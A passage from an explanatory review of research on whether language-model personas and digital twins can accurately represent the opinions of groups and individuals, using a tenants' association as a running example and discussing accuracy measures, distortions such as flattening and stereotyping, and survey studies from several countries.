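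where an answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and for the pensioners and the delegate it is about 0.32. On an ordered scale it can mislead. If every pensioner answers 5, a delegate that predicts all 4s and a delegate that predicts all 1s both score 1, although the first is much closer. The Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4.

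With only two possible answers, a tester can simply subtract one percentage from the other.

### Eight questions in South Korea

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared the answers of 640 simulated Korean personas with real survey answers before having some of the personas debate. There were equal numbers of personas for each combination of sex, age band, education and region, and each had a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on eight policy questions from a 2025 survey on the environment and a survey on low birth rates. The main model was GPT-6-sol, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

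Across demographic groups, the personas' support for a position differed from the real group's by an average of 29 percentage points. The average gap was 21 points for the closest group and 40 for the furthest. The team also checked 110 cases in which one real group favored a position more than another, such as women more than men. The personas got the direction right in 49 cases, reversed it in 51, and tied in 10. They did no better in the 39 cases where the real groups differed by more than 5 points, getting the direction right in 14 and reversing it in 19.

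Simulated answers can reverse the real difference between age groups. One question asked whether to solve environmental problems through stronger penalties or through voluntary efforts first. Among real respondents, 53 percent of those aged 60 and over preferred penalties, compared with 49 percent of those aged 19 to 29. Among the simulated personas, 32 percent of the older group and 39 percent of the younger group did. The simulation made older people appear the most opposed to penalties, although most of them were in favor.

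Jang and colleagues then removed parts of the persona prompt to see what each part contributed. The figures are the percentage choosing the first of the two positions:

| Question (first position) | Real people | No persona | Demographics only | Full persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 38 | 43 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70 | 1 | 89 | 97 |
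| Renewables before recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 76 | 12 |
| Flexible work before higher leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare before better teaching | 58 | 100 | 90 | 79 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Easier home loans before housing quotas | 53 | 49 | 97 | 98 |
| Average gap from real people | – | 41 | 30 | 31 |

Adding age, sex, education and region to the prompt brought the model's answers 11 points closer to the public's, but adding life stories brought them no closer on average. The persona prompts clearly changed the answers. On renewable technology, the full persona reduced the model's support from unanimous to 12 percent, overshooting the public's actual figure of 51 percent.

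The Korean public was fairly evenly split on all eight questions, so guessing 50 percent every time would have missed by only 9 points on average, far less than any version of the simulation did. Most of the simulation's error came from its nearly unanimous answers. This is a serious fault in a delegate because it could lead a committee to think there was no minority to consult.

The personas also agreed with each other too often within small groups. The team used the original questionnaires, which offered more options and asked for a first and second choice. On three environmental questions, two real people of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two personas matched the same way.

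Several checks make it unlikely that one odd setting produced these results. In the main run, the model gave its most likely answer each time, but the average gap was still 31 points when its answers could vary randomly. Weighting the personas to match the survey's population also made little difference. With 256 American personas and five Pew questions, the gap was 33 points. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested were 23 to 31 points away from the Korean public, with DeepSeek-V4.1 the closest. GPT-4.1-mini, a much older model, did about as well as GPT-6-sol. None of the six got the direction of group differences right in more than 51 of the 110 cases. Some were small models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, and all six ran without reasoning, so a larger model that reasons first might do better.

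Another part of the study used 498 agents built from the records of real people surveyed in South Korea in 2017 about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the real panel members who took a side, 57 percent wanted to resume construction. The six models' figures ranged from 29 to 89 percent, and only one was statistically compatible with the real result. However, when two real groups differed by more than 5 percentage points, the models usually identified the more supportive one. The profiles included the party each person supported, which may have helped, since nuclear power is a partisan issue in South Korea. The models' estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

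### Better averages in Singapore

Simulations have done better elsewhere, at least on averages. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 people who answered the World Values Survey in Singapore, based on 14 traits per person. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration (8 questions) and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified (19 questions).

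The "slow" procedure sends the model one question or a small block at a time and starts afresh after each. The "fast" procedure puts the whole questionnaire into a single prompt. Researchers have mostly preferred the slow one, partly to stop earlier questions from influencing later ones. Lam and colleagues produced 30 simulated copies of each person both ways. The slow procedure took 335 hours and cost about \$604, while the fast one took 50 hours and cost \$302. The fast results were at least as close to the real answers.

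The paper reports error in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The fast sample's average answer missed the real one by 0.37 standard deviations and the slow sample's by 0.40, which the paper counts as moderately faithful. An error that large can still matter in a vote. If opinions follow a bell curve and half the group supports a proposal, shifting everyone 0.4 standard deviations toward support would raise it to about 66 percent. The error was also well above average on some questions. Real Singaporeans rated the acceptability of divorce at 4.1 out of 10, while both simulations put it above 6.

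The spread of opinion was much further off, with the simulated samples keeping only 23 to 24 percent of the real standard deviation. On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. For instance, all of them agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. Answers about homosexuality were an exception and kept about two-thirds of the real spread. Lam and colleagues think this is because the model recognizes homosexuality as a live moral dispute in Singapore. If they are right, a delegate might show disagreement on well-known disputes but miss it on something nobody has written about, such as a lift.

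The simulations also misrepresented how opinions go together. The team measured how strongly each pair of immigration answers was related in the simulated data and compared the results with the real survey. The correlation between the two was 0.42 for the fast sample and 0.28 for the slow one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a sample that matched the real answers to each question separately could be full of simulated people with combinations of views that hardly anyone holds. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* is about this problem.

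A Pew report on digital twins reached similar conclusions about the United States. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

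Fine-tuning may narrow these gaps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on data from past experiments. Its predicted distributions were 13.2 percent closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The training also reduced a measure of demographic bias by 10.6 percent. However, a 29-point gap that shrank by 13.2 percent would still be about 25 points.

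### Predicting experiments is a different task

The best results for simulated people come from experiments, in which researchers show one group a message, show another group something else, and compare the answers. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 such experiments on representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human judges. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

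This is consistent with the Korean results, because a simulation can get an effect right while getting the level of support wrong. Suppose a leaflet about the lift raises pensioners' support from 60 to 65 percent, and a simulation has it rising from 90 to 95. The simulation is right about the leaflet's effect but 30 points too high on pensioners' support. Any error that is the same with and without the leaflet cancels out when the researcher subtracts one figure from the other. A delegate needs the level of support as well as the change, because the level determines whether pensioners would accept the deal.

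Opposite effects can cancel out across subgroups, just as errors can. If the leaflet raises support by 6 points among working-age members and lowers it by 10 among pensioners, support in the whole association rises by 3.6 points. A model that predicts a rise of 3.6 points in both groups gets the average effect exactly right but wrongly predicts that the leaflet will raise support among pensioners.

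A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If a model doubles every effect, the correlation with the real effects is still perfect. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the team, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 did roughly this. He also notes that the predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew found that simulated opinions were less accurate for Republicans. The studies used different models and methods, but their results don't conflict, because a simulation could predict how Republicans react to a message better than it predicts what they believe.

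Averages were also easier to reproduce than more detailed patterns in *Can AI replace human subjects?* (Cui et al., 2024), a study of 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects, which are differences averaged over everyone, but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions don't always involve demographic groups, but some do, such as when a leaflet persuades younger tenants and annoys older ones. Tenants could reasonably use a simulation to choose which of two leaflets to try first, then show that leaflet to some real older tenants before printing it in bulk.

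### Small changes in the question

A simulated group's answer can depend heavily on how the tester asks the question. In the main Korean test, 12 percent of GPT-6-sol personas put renewable energy technology ahead of recycling technology. When Jang and colleagues gave the same personas the original questionnaire and scored it as the survey had, the figure was 94 percent. The real figure was 51 percent. Support for putting climate adaptation first fell from 97 percent to 50. These large shifts barely changed the average gap between simulated and real answers, which went from 29 points to 31 across the seven comparable questions.

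The team also had the personas rate each of the two positions separately. On seven of the eight questions, more than 99 percent of them supported both positions at least somewhat. People can sincerely want both a lift and a lower rent, but a delegate that supports every option doesn't help them when the landlord offers only one of the two.

Human answers depend on wording too. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* notes that people taking surveys endorse more options when they have to answer yes or no to each than when they tick all that apply. A delegate that never reacted to wording would therefore differ from its members. The fair test is to put two versions of a question to both members and delegate and see whether their answers change by similar amounts. For the tenants, this might mean asking half the members whether they would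 "pay more for a lift" and the other half whether they would "give up a lift to pay less".

### Questions the model may have seen

Models learn from text that includes published surveys. If a model's training text includes a poll showing that 45 percent of Americans approve of the president, the model can reproduce that figure even if it cannot infer anyone's opinion on a new subject. Testers call this leakage, and it makes a model look more accurate on old surveys than it would be on a new question, such as the one about the tenants' lift.

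Some results fit this explanation. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. Opinions about a president follow party lines closely and may be easier to predict from a profile, so leakage is not the only possible cause.

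Other evidence suggests that leakage does not explain everything. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the correlation with real effects remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. Jang and colleagues checked for leakage in the nuclear poll, in which the panel had finally recommended resuming construction. All six models stated this correctly when asked without a persona. The team then repeated the test with a fictional name for the reactors. If knowledge of the real result had been distorting the simulated answers, hiding it should have brought them closer to the panel's. No model improved by more than 2 points, and three got worse. In this case, a model could report the correct outcome when asked directly and still give wrong answers when simulating the panel.

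### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, has designed a general test of how well models represent groups. Despite its name, *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* scores predictions about demographic groups rather than digital twins of individual people. The test has three steps.

The tester describes a group to the model and supplies some of the group's real survey answers. In CIP's example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25, 70 percent of whom found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The tester then asks about a question whose answers the model was not given, such as how acceptable the group finds emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The model predicts what percentage of the group chose each possible answer, and the tester compares these predictions with the real percentages.

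Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, explains that the real answers come from Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions that CIP runs every two months with people from over 70 countries. CIP wants to know whether a model predicts a group's answers accurately, whether its predictions improve with more information about the group, and whether it is equally accurate for different populations. A model might, for example, predict young city-dwellers well and older villagers badly.

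CIP described the framework as a pilot and planned to rank models publicly, but it did not specify which distance measure it would use or report any scores. The World Association for Public Opinion Research announced a webinar on the framework for February 2026 (WAPOR's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*).

The design has two advantages for the tenants. It gives the model the group's own answers as well as its demographics, and Jarrett and colleagues found that people's other opinions helped far more than a demographic profile. It also asks for percentages, which avoids rewarding a model that always gives the most common answer. But a good score on percentages shows only that the model can describe the pensioners' disagreements. It might still ignore those disagreements when it writes a letter to the landlord.

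The committee could run a small version of this test with its own survey. It would give the delegate the pensioners' answers on rent and repairs, withhold their answers on the lift, and measure the Wasserstein distance between the delegate's prediction and those withheld answers. Leakage would hardly be a concern, because the answers would be new and private. The simplest baseline for the score would be the whole association's answers on the lift. If those are closer to the pensioners' answers than the delegate's prediction is, the committee would do better to assume that pensioners think like everyone else than to ask the delegate.

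## Do digital twins of individual members do better?

Silicon samples start from traits that many people share, such as age and education, which may be one reason their simulated members agree so much. A digital twin starts from one person's own words or survey answers. In the broadest test so far, from 2025, this extra information hardly improved predictions of what each person would say. A study revised in 2026 used a newer model and more relevant information and got clearly better results, although its twins still disagreed with each other less than real people do.

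### From an interview to a twin

The tenants' committee could interview each of the 1,000 members about the building, put each transcript into a separate prompt to create a digital twin of that member, and ask every twin about the landlord's latest offer. Adding up all the answers would estimate the association's position, and adding up those from the 150 pensioners' twins would estimate the pensioners' position.

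A single persona prompt for "the pensioners" is much cheaper, but nobody can break it down into individuals. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, note that researchers can combine twins into any group, including groups they didn't have in mind when they built the twins. If a new offer divides the top floor from the ground floor, the committee can regroup its twins by floor without interviewing anyone again.

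Much of the research draws on data from two groups of Americans. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 adults, and an AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours. It asked 99 set questions, beginning with the person's life story, and about 82 follow-up questions of its own. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. They then filled in surveys and played games for real money, and did both again two weeks later.

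Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead in *Twin-2K-500*. In early 2025, each of 2,058 adults spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. The last session repeated 88 of the questions. The team kept the answers to those 88 out of the prompts and used them to test the twins.

### Scoring a twin against a person's own consistency

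People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so even a perfect twin would sometimes miss. Researchers allow for this by comparing the twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency. For an answer on a numerical scale, Toubia and colleagues define accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{|t-h|}{R},$$

where $t$ is the twin's answer, $h$ is the human's and $R$ is the distance between the ends of the scale. If a pensioner answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and her twin answers 4, the accuracy is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. On a yes-or-no question it is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

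Normalized accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. Toubia and colleagues' twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, had a raw accuracy of 72 percent. Participants reproduced their own answers with 82 percent accuracy, so the twins' normalized accuracy was 88 percent.

The normalized score overstates how closely the twins copy people, because even random guessing scores high on it. Random answers were 59 percent accurate on these questions, which normalizes to 72 percent. The twins' accuracy was a little over halfway between random guessing and people's own consistency.

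Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They reported a normalized accuracy of 85 percent for the first version. In 2026 they reran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, which picked the person's exact answer 60.4 percent of the time from demographics alone, 69.4 percent from the interview, and 72.8 percent from the interview and other survey answers together. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the best twins reached about 92 percent after normalization. However, always giving the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3 percent, or 75 percent normalized. Before normalization, the demographic version beat that baseline by only about one point, and the best twins beat it by more than 13.

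### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. The team, mostly at Columbia University, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They preregistered the studies, which means that they recorded their plans in advance, including 164 outcomes to measure, such as how willing someone was to share a news article. Each twin, now running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as its human. The team compared these full twins with simpler alternatives:

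| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's own answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. The advantage over a model given only demographics was small enough that it could be chance. The twins' averages also differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the human averages about as well.

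The full twins did improve on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues use an example, adapted here to the tenants, to explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Two pensioners of the same age rate the lift 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. From demographics alone, the model cannot tell them apart and predicts 3 for both, which is one point off each time. With their earlier answers, it predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, so accuracy stays at 0.83, but the twins now show which pensioner wants the lift more. On a real question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

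Some studies report much higher correlations because they calculate them across questions for one person instead of across people for one question. If nearly every tenant cares more about heating than about repainting the stairs, a twin that uses only this fact will correlate well with every tenant across questions, but it can't predict which tenants want the lift. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), Zhang and Ma measured both kinds of correlation on newer models and found medium to large correlations across questions. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

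### Five distortions, and a test for each

The twins were too similar to one another. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers had a lower standard deviation than people's did, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. Among the tenants, this would appear as flattening.

They also found stereotyping. The full twins, with hundreds of a person's answers in their prompts, answered more like personas given only demographic facts, such as age, income and party, than like the people they were modeled on. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means answers at opposite ends, the full twins were 0.132 from the demographic personas, 0.175 from the model with no personal information, and 0.252 from the actual people.

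Some distance between a twin and its human is unavoidable, since participants in Toubia and colleagues' retest were about 0.18 away from their own earlier answers. A fairer comparison is how far the twins and the people each were from the demographic personas. The people's answers were 0.254 away, almost twice as far as the twins', so the twins' answers were still too close to the personas'.

Accuracy was lower for people with less education or income, and for those whose political views or religious attendance were not moderate. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. To test for it, they trained a separate statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then plotted how predicted accuracy changed with each trait while the others were held fixed. If the same pattern held in the association, tenants who left school early or had strong views would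 have the least accurate twins.

Ideological bias shows up as differences between twins and humans that lean the same way across unrelated subjects. The twins were more likely than the humans to say that people are fair and can be trusted. They were also more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more accepting of hiring algorithms, and less bothered by targeted advertising. A tenant's twin with these leanings might trust the landlord's promises too much.

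The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which twins know more and reason better than the people they represent. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the right answer, 54. The researchers also described a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing those who caught it, and a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of killing those who took it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of twins.

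Peng and colleagues recommend testing for hyper-rationality with unfamiliar questions to avoid leakage from famous experiments. One of their studies looked at whether people stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous setting, organ donation, where the participants showed none. Only the participants showed the effect in a less familiar setting, green energy.

### Better models or better information?

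Newer models made little difference to most of these results. Peng and colleagues reran the mega-study with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 still gave the best overall results, with an average correlation of 0.232, once they removed the randomness from its answers. Morris and colleagues, who combined twins' answers to reproduce polls, also reported no gain from more data or bigger models.

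Zhang and Ma repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, so none improved meaningfully on GPT-4.1-mini's 71.7 percent. The models differed more in how closely their mistakes resembled human ones. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human patterns in decision-making, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7.

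Peng and colleagues also checked whether the earlier answers contained enough information to predict people's responses. They gave the same answers to an ordinary prediction program and let it learn from up to 650 people's real responses to the question it had to predict, which the twins were not given. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29. A person's personality scores and puzzle results may be weak predictors of what she thinks of a hiring algorithm, however good the model is.

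More relevant information seems to help. When Zhang and Ma built twins to predict personality, a selection of answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as all the answers together. Park and colleagues' best twins had long interviews plus answers to other questions from the survey they were trying to predict. On Claude Opus 5.5, they compare with demographic personas as follows:

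| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Error in average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Strength of link between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Agreement with the model default | 75% | 64% | – |
| Agreement with the person | 61% | 73% | 80% |

The last two rows, which come from 200 participants, reverse the Columbia results on individuation and stereotyping. On individuation, the full twins agreed with their humans more often than with the model default. On stereotyping, they agreed with their humans 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic prediction. These are improvements, but on most measures of distortion the richer information closed only about half the gap between the twins and people.

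The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, probably contributed to this result. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, adding interviews and surveys corrected less of the error in the averages. But with only demographics, GPT-4o lost little of the spread in answers, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30 percent. A newer model may therefore make better use of an interview but give more uniform answers without one.

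One possible reason is the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a helpful assistant. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues in which base models from the Qwen family predicted human behavior better with each generation. The assistants made from these models, which are the versions most people use, did not gain as much, so the gap between the two grew.

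Richer information did not always help. In games played for real money, Park and colleagues' best twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.27 for demographics alone or the 0.28 for always guessing the average choice. This is worrying for a delegate that has to bargain, because making choices with money at stake is closer to bargaining than answering an opinion survey is.

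The results on fairness were mixed too. When the first version came out, Park told Stanford HAI that interviews made models less likely to fall back on generalizations about race (*AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*). But in the 2026 version, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 1.8 points wider for interview twins than for demographic personas. The gap between political groups narrowed from 7.9 points to 5.2 when the twins had both interviews and surveys.

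Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the 2026 revisions afterwards.

Interviewing every tenant for two hours would take 2,000 hours. Park and colleagues found that randomly deleting 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, which kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. They conclude that much shorter interviews are still useful. A short interview about rent, repairs and the lift might do even better because more of it would be relevant, but nobody has tested this.

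### Twins from old records and social media posts

An organization may already have enough information about its members to skip the interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They put up to 766 answers in each full twin's prompt and tested it on 183 questions they had held back. Accuracy was highest with Gemma 4, at 78.8 percent, and correlation was highest with Qwen 3, at 0.59, about three times the Columbia figure. Averaged over all setups, Qwen 3's answers varied almost as much as the real people's.

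The choice of questions may explain much of this success. Only about 7 of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality, while about two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work and income. A person's job predicts her income well, but is less useful for predicting whether she would pay more rent to have a lift in her building.

In the same study, extra information about a person raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the questions where the model was least accurate without it, compared with 2.2 points where it was most accurate. The information therefore helped most when a person's answer was not the obvious one, which is when a minority needs a twin to be accurate. Twins were also generally more accurate when their prompts contained people's exact answers rather than written summaries. For example, one woman answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, but the summary said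 only that she does not get annoyed, which lost the strength of her answer.

Social media posts worked less well. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The models were GPT-4 and three much smaller ones, all old by the standards of late 2026. Their average errors were often low, but sometimes just as low when the model saw no posts. On openness to new experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.5 points on average, but by about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores. A low average error can thus make a twin seem tailored to each person when its answers mainly suit typical people.

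A better interview may reduce this problem. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2026) describes an interview based on the methods psychologists use to develop personality questionnaires and reports that it made simulated personality data vary more like human data.

### What happens when the committee adds them up

Errors that differ from twin to twin tend to cancel out in a large group, but errors that all twins share do not. Chen and colleagues' formula for AI representatives can illustrate this. If each twin gives the weight $\lambda$ to its member's view and the rest to the model default $d$, the average twin answers

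$$\lambda \bar{x} + (1-\lambda)d,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the members' true average. The number of twins does not appear in this formula. If pensioners rate the lift at 80 out of 100 on average, the default is 40 and $\lambda$ is one half, the twins will average 60, whether there are 15 of them or 150. The spread of their answers will also be half as wide as it should be.

In Twin-2K-500, about 45 percent of the participants supported more deportations of immigrants, but at most 26 percent of their twins did, since 74 percent opposed them. Having more than 2,000 twins did not correct the error.

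Choosing twins by individual accuracy alone can also erase a minority. Suppose the interviews leave a 60 percent chance that each pensioner wants the lift. If every twin answers "yes", 60 percent of the answers match the pensioners' own, but support looks unanimous, as in the silicon samples. If each twin instead answers at random with the same odds, the total is about right, but only 52 percent of the answers match ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Adding up the probabilities without rounding each one to yes or no, as a mutual fund could, avoids this conflict if the probabilities are accurate.

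On present evidence, the combined answers of twins built from general questionnaires mostly match the model's default answers, with some adjustment for demographics. Twins that run on a recent model and are built from relevant interviews and surveys reflect much more of the individual, but their combined answers still need checking against real ones.

The committee can check whether the twins' answers depend on the interviews by running all 1,000 twins twice, once with the interviews and once with them left blank. If the pensioners' total barely changes, the 150 pensioner twins are probably just giving the model's default answer.

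## How can flattening, stereotyping and caricature be measured?

If the pensioners' twins give the same answers with and without their interviews, the committee knows that something is wrong, but not whether it is flattening, caricature or stereotyping. Flattening makes the pensioners' predicted answers too similar to one another, while caricature makes them too different from everyone else's. Stereotyping can get the pensioners' total exactly right while assigning the answers to the wrong people.

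Suppose 90 of the 150 pensioners are women, 60 percent of each sex want the lift, and all of them have told the delegate whether they want it. A delegate that ignores this and answers yes for every woman and no for every man still reports 90 votes for the lift, which is the true total. But it is right about only 54 women and 24 men, or 78 of the 150 pensioners. The tester can find this fault only by comparing answers person by person or by looking at the men and women separately.

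### Disagreement within a group

The simplest measure of flattening is the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones. In the committee's lift survey, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of pensioners chose the answers 1 to 5, while the delegate predicted 0, 5, 10, 35 and 50 percent. The real answers have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 1.75, and the predicted answers have a variance of 0.71. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so

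$$\text{spread ratio} = \frac{\sqrt{0.71}}{\sqrt{1.75}} = \frac{0.84}{1.32} = 0.64.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the delegate shows as much spread as the members. This delegate's ratio is a little under two-thirds. The ratio was under a quarter for the simulated Singaporeans and 0.87 for the best American twins.

A prediction can have a good spread ratio and still be very inaccurate. If the delegate reversed the pensioners' answers, putting 30 percent at 1 and 10 percent at 5, the ratio would be exactly 1. The tester therefore also needs the Wasserstein distance, to check that the predicted answers fall at the right points on the scale.

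### Simulated members with no real counterpart

Both of these measures assess one question at a time. For example, half the pensioners might want the lift and be willing to pay for it, while the other half don't want it and would pay nothing. A simulation might instead have half wanting the lift but refusing to pay, and half offering to pay for a lift they don't want. Each question splits 50–50 among both the real and the simulated pensioners, so the simulation gets a perfect score on each question, even though no real pensioner holds either simulated combination of views.

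In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko propose a measure for this problem. They treat each person as a list of answers to 100 questions and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated person. They then take the distance within which 95 percent of real people have a simulated neighbor, written $d^{95}_{H\to G}$, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

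$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

If 95 percent of pensioners have another real pensioner within a distance of 0.20, but it takes a distance of 0.25 for 95 percent to have a simulated one, the coverage gap is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. A gap of 1 means that the simulation covers the group as well as a second sample of real people would.

A companion measure starts from the simulated people and looks for their nearest real neighbors:

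$$\text{off-support ratio} = \frac{d^{95}_{G\to H}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

A value above 1 means that some simulated people are unusually far from any real person. A value below 1 can still indicate a problem if the coverage gap is above 1, because the simulated people have then clustered around typical members and left the others without a match. Kumagae and Kaneko call this contraction.

They tested six models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, simulating 100 people for each profile of up to eight traits. They compared the models with three simple statistical methods. The first draws each answer independently, in the proportions that real people gave. The second, a copula, also preserves how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. The third sorts people into two types and draws each person's answers in the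 proportions for their type.

| Source of simulated people | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
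| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Two types | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that doesn't account for how one person's opinions fit together. The comparison favors the statistical methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people used for scoring. They present these methods as reference points rather than competitors. A separate sample of real people scored 1.00 on both surveys.

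On the election survey, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced a narrower range of people than the real respondents, so a committee that used either model to represent its pensioners would tend to miss the unusual ones. Qwen3.5-9B instead produced people unlike any respondent, so the committee would hear from simulated pensioners who resemble none of its real ones.

Adding simulated people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the values survey, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

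### Gaps between groups

Caricature shows up in a comparison between groups. In the tenants' survey, the real average on the lift question is 3.0 for working-age members and 3.5 for pensioners. The delegate puts them at 2.9 and 4.3. Dividing the predicted gap by the real one gives

$$\frac{4.3-2.9}{3.5-3.0} = \frac{1.4}{0.5} = 2.8,$$

so the delegate makes the two groups look almost three times as far apart as they are. This ratio is only an illustration, not an established measure. It becomes unstable when the real groups barely differ. If the real gap were 0.05, the same prediction would score 28.

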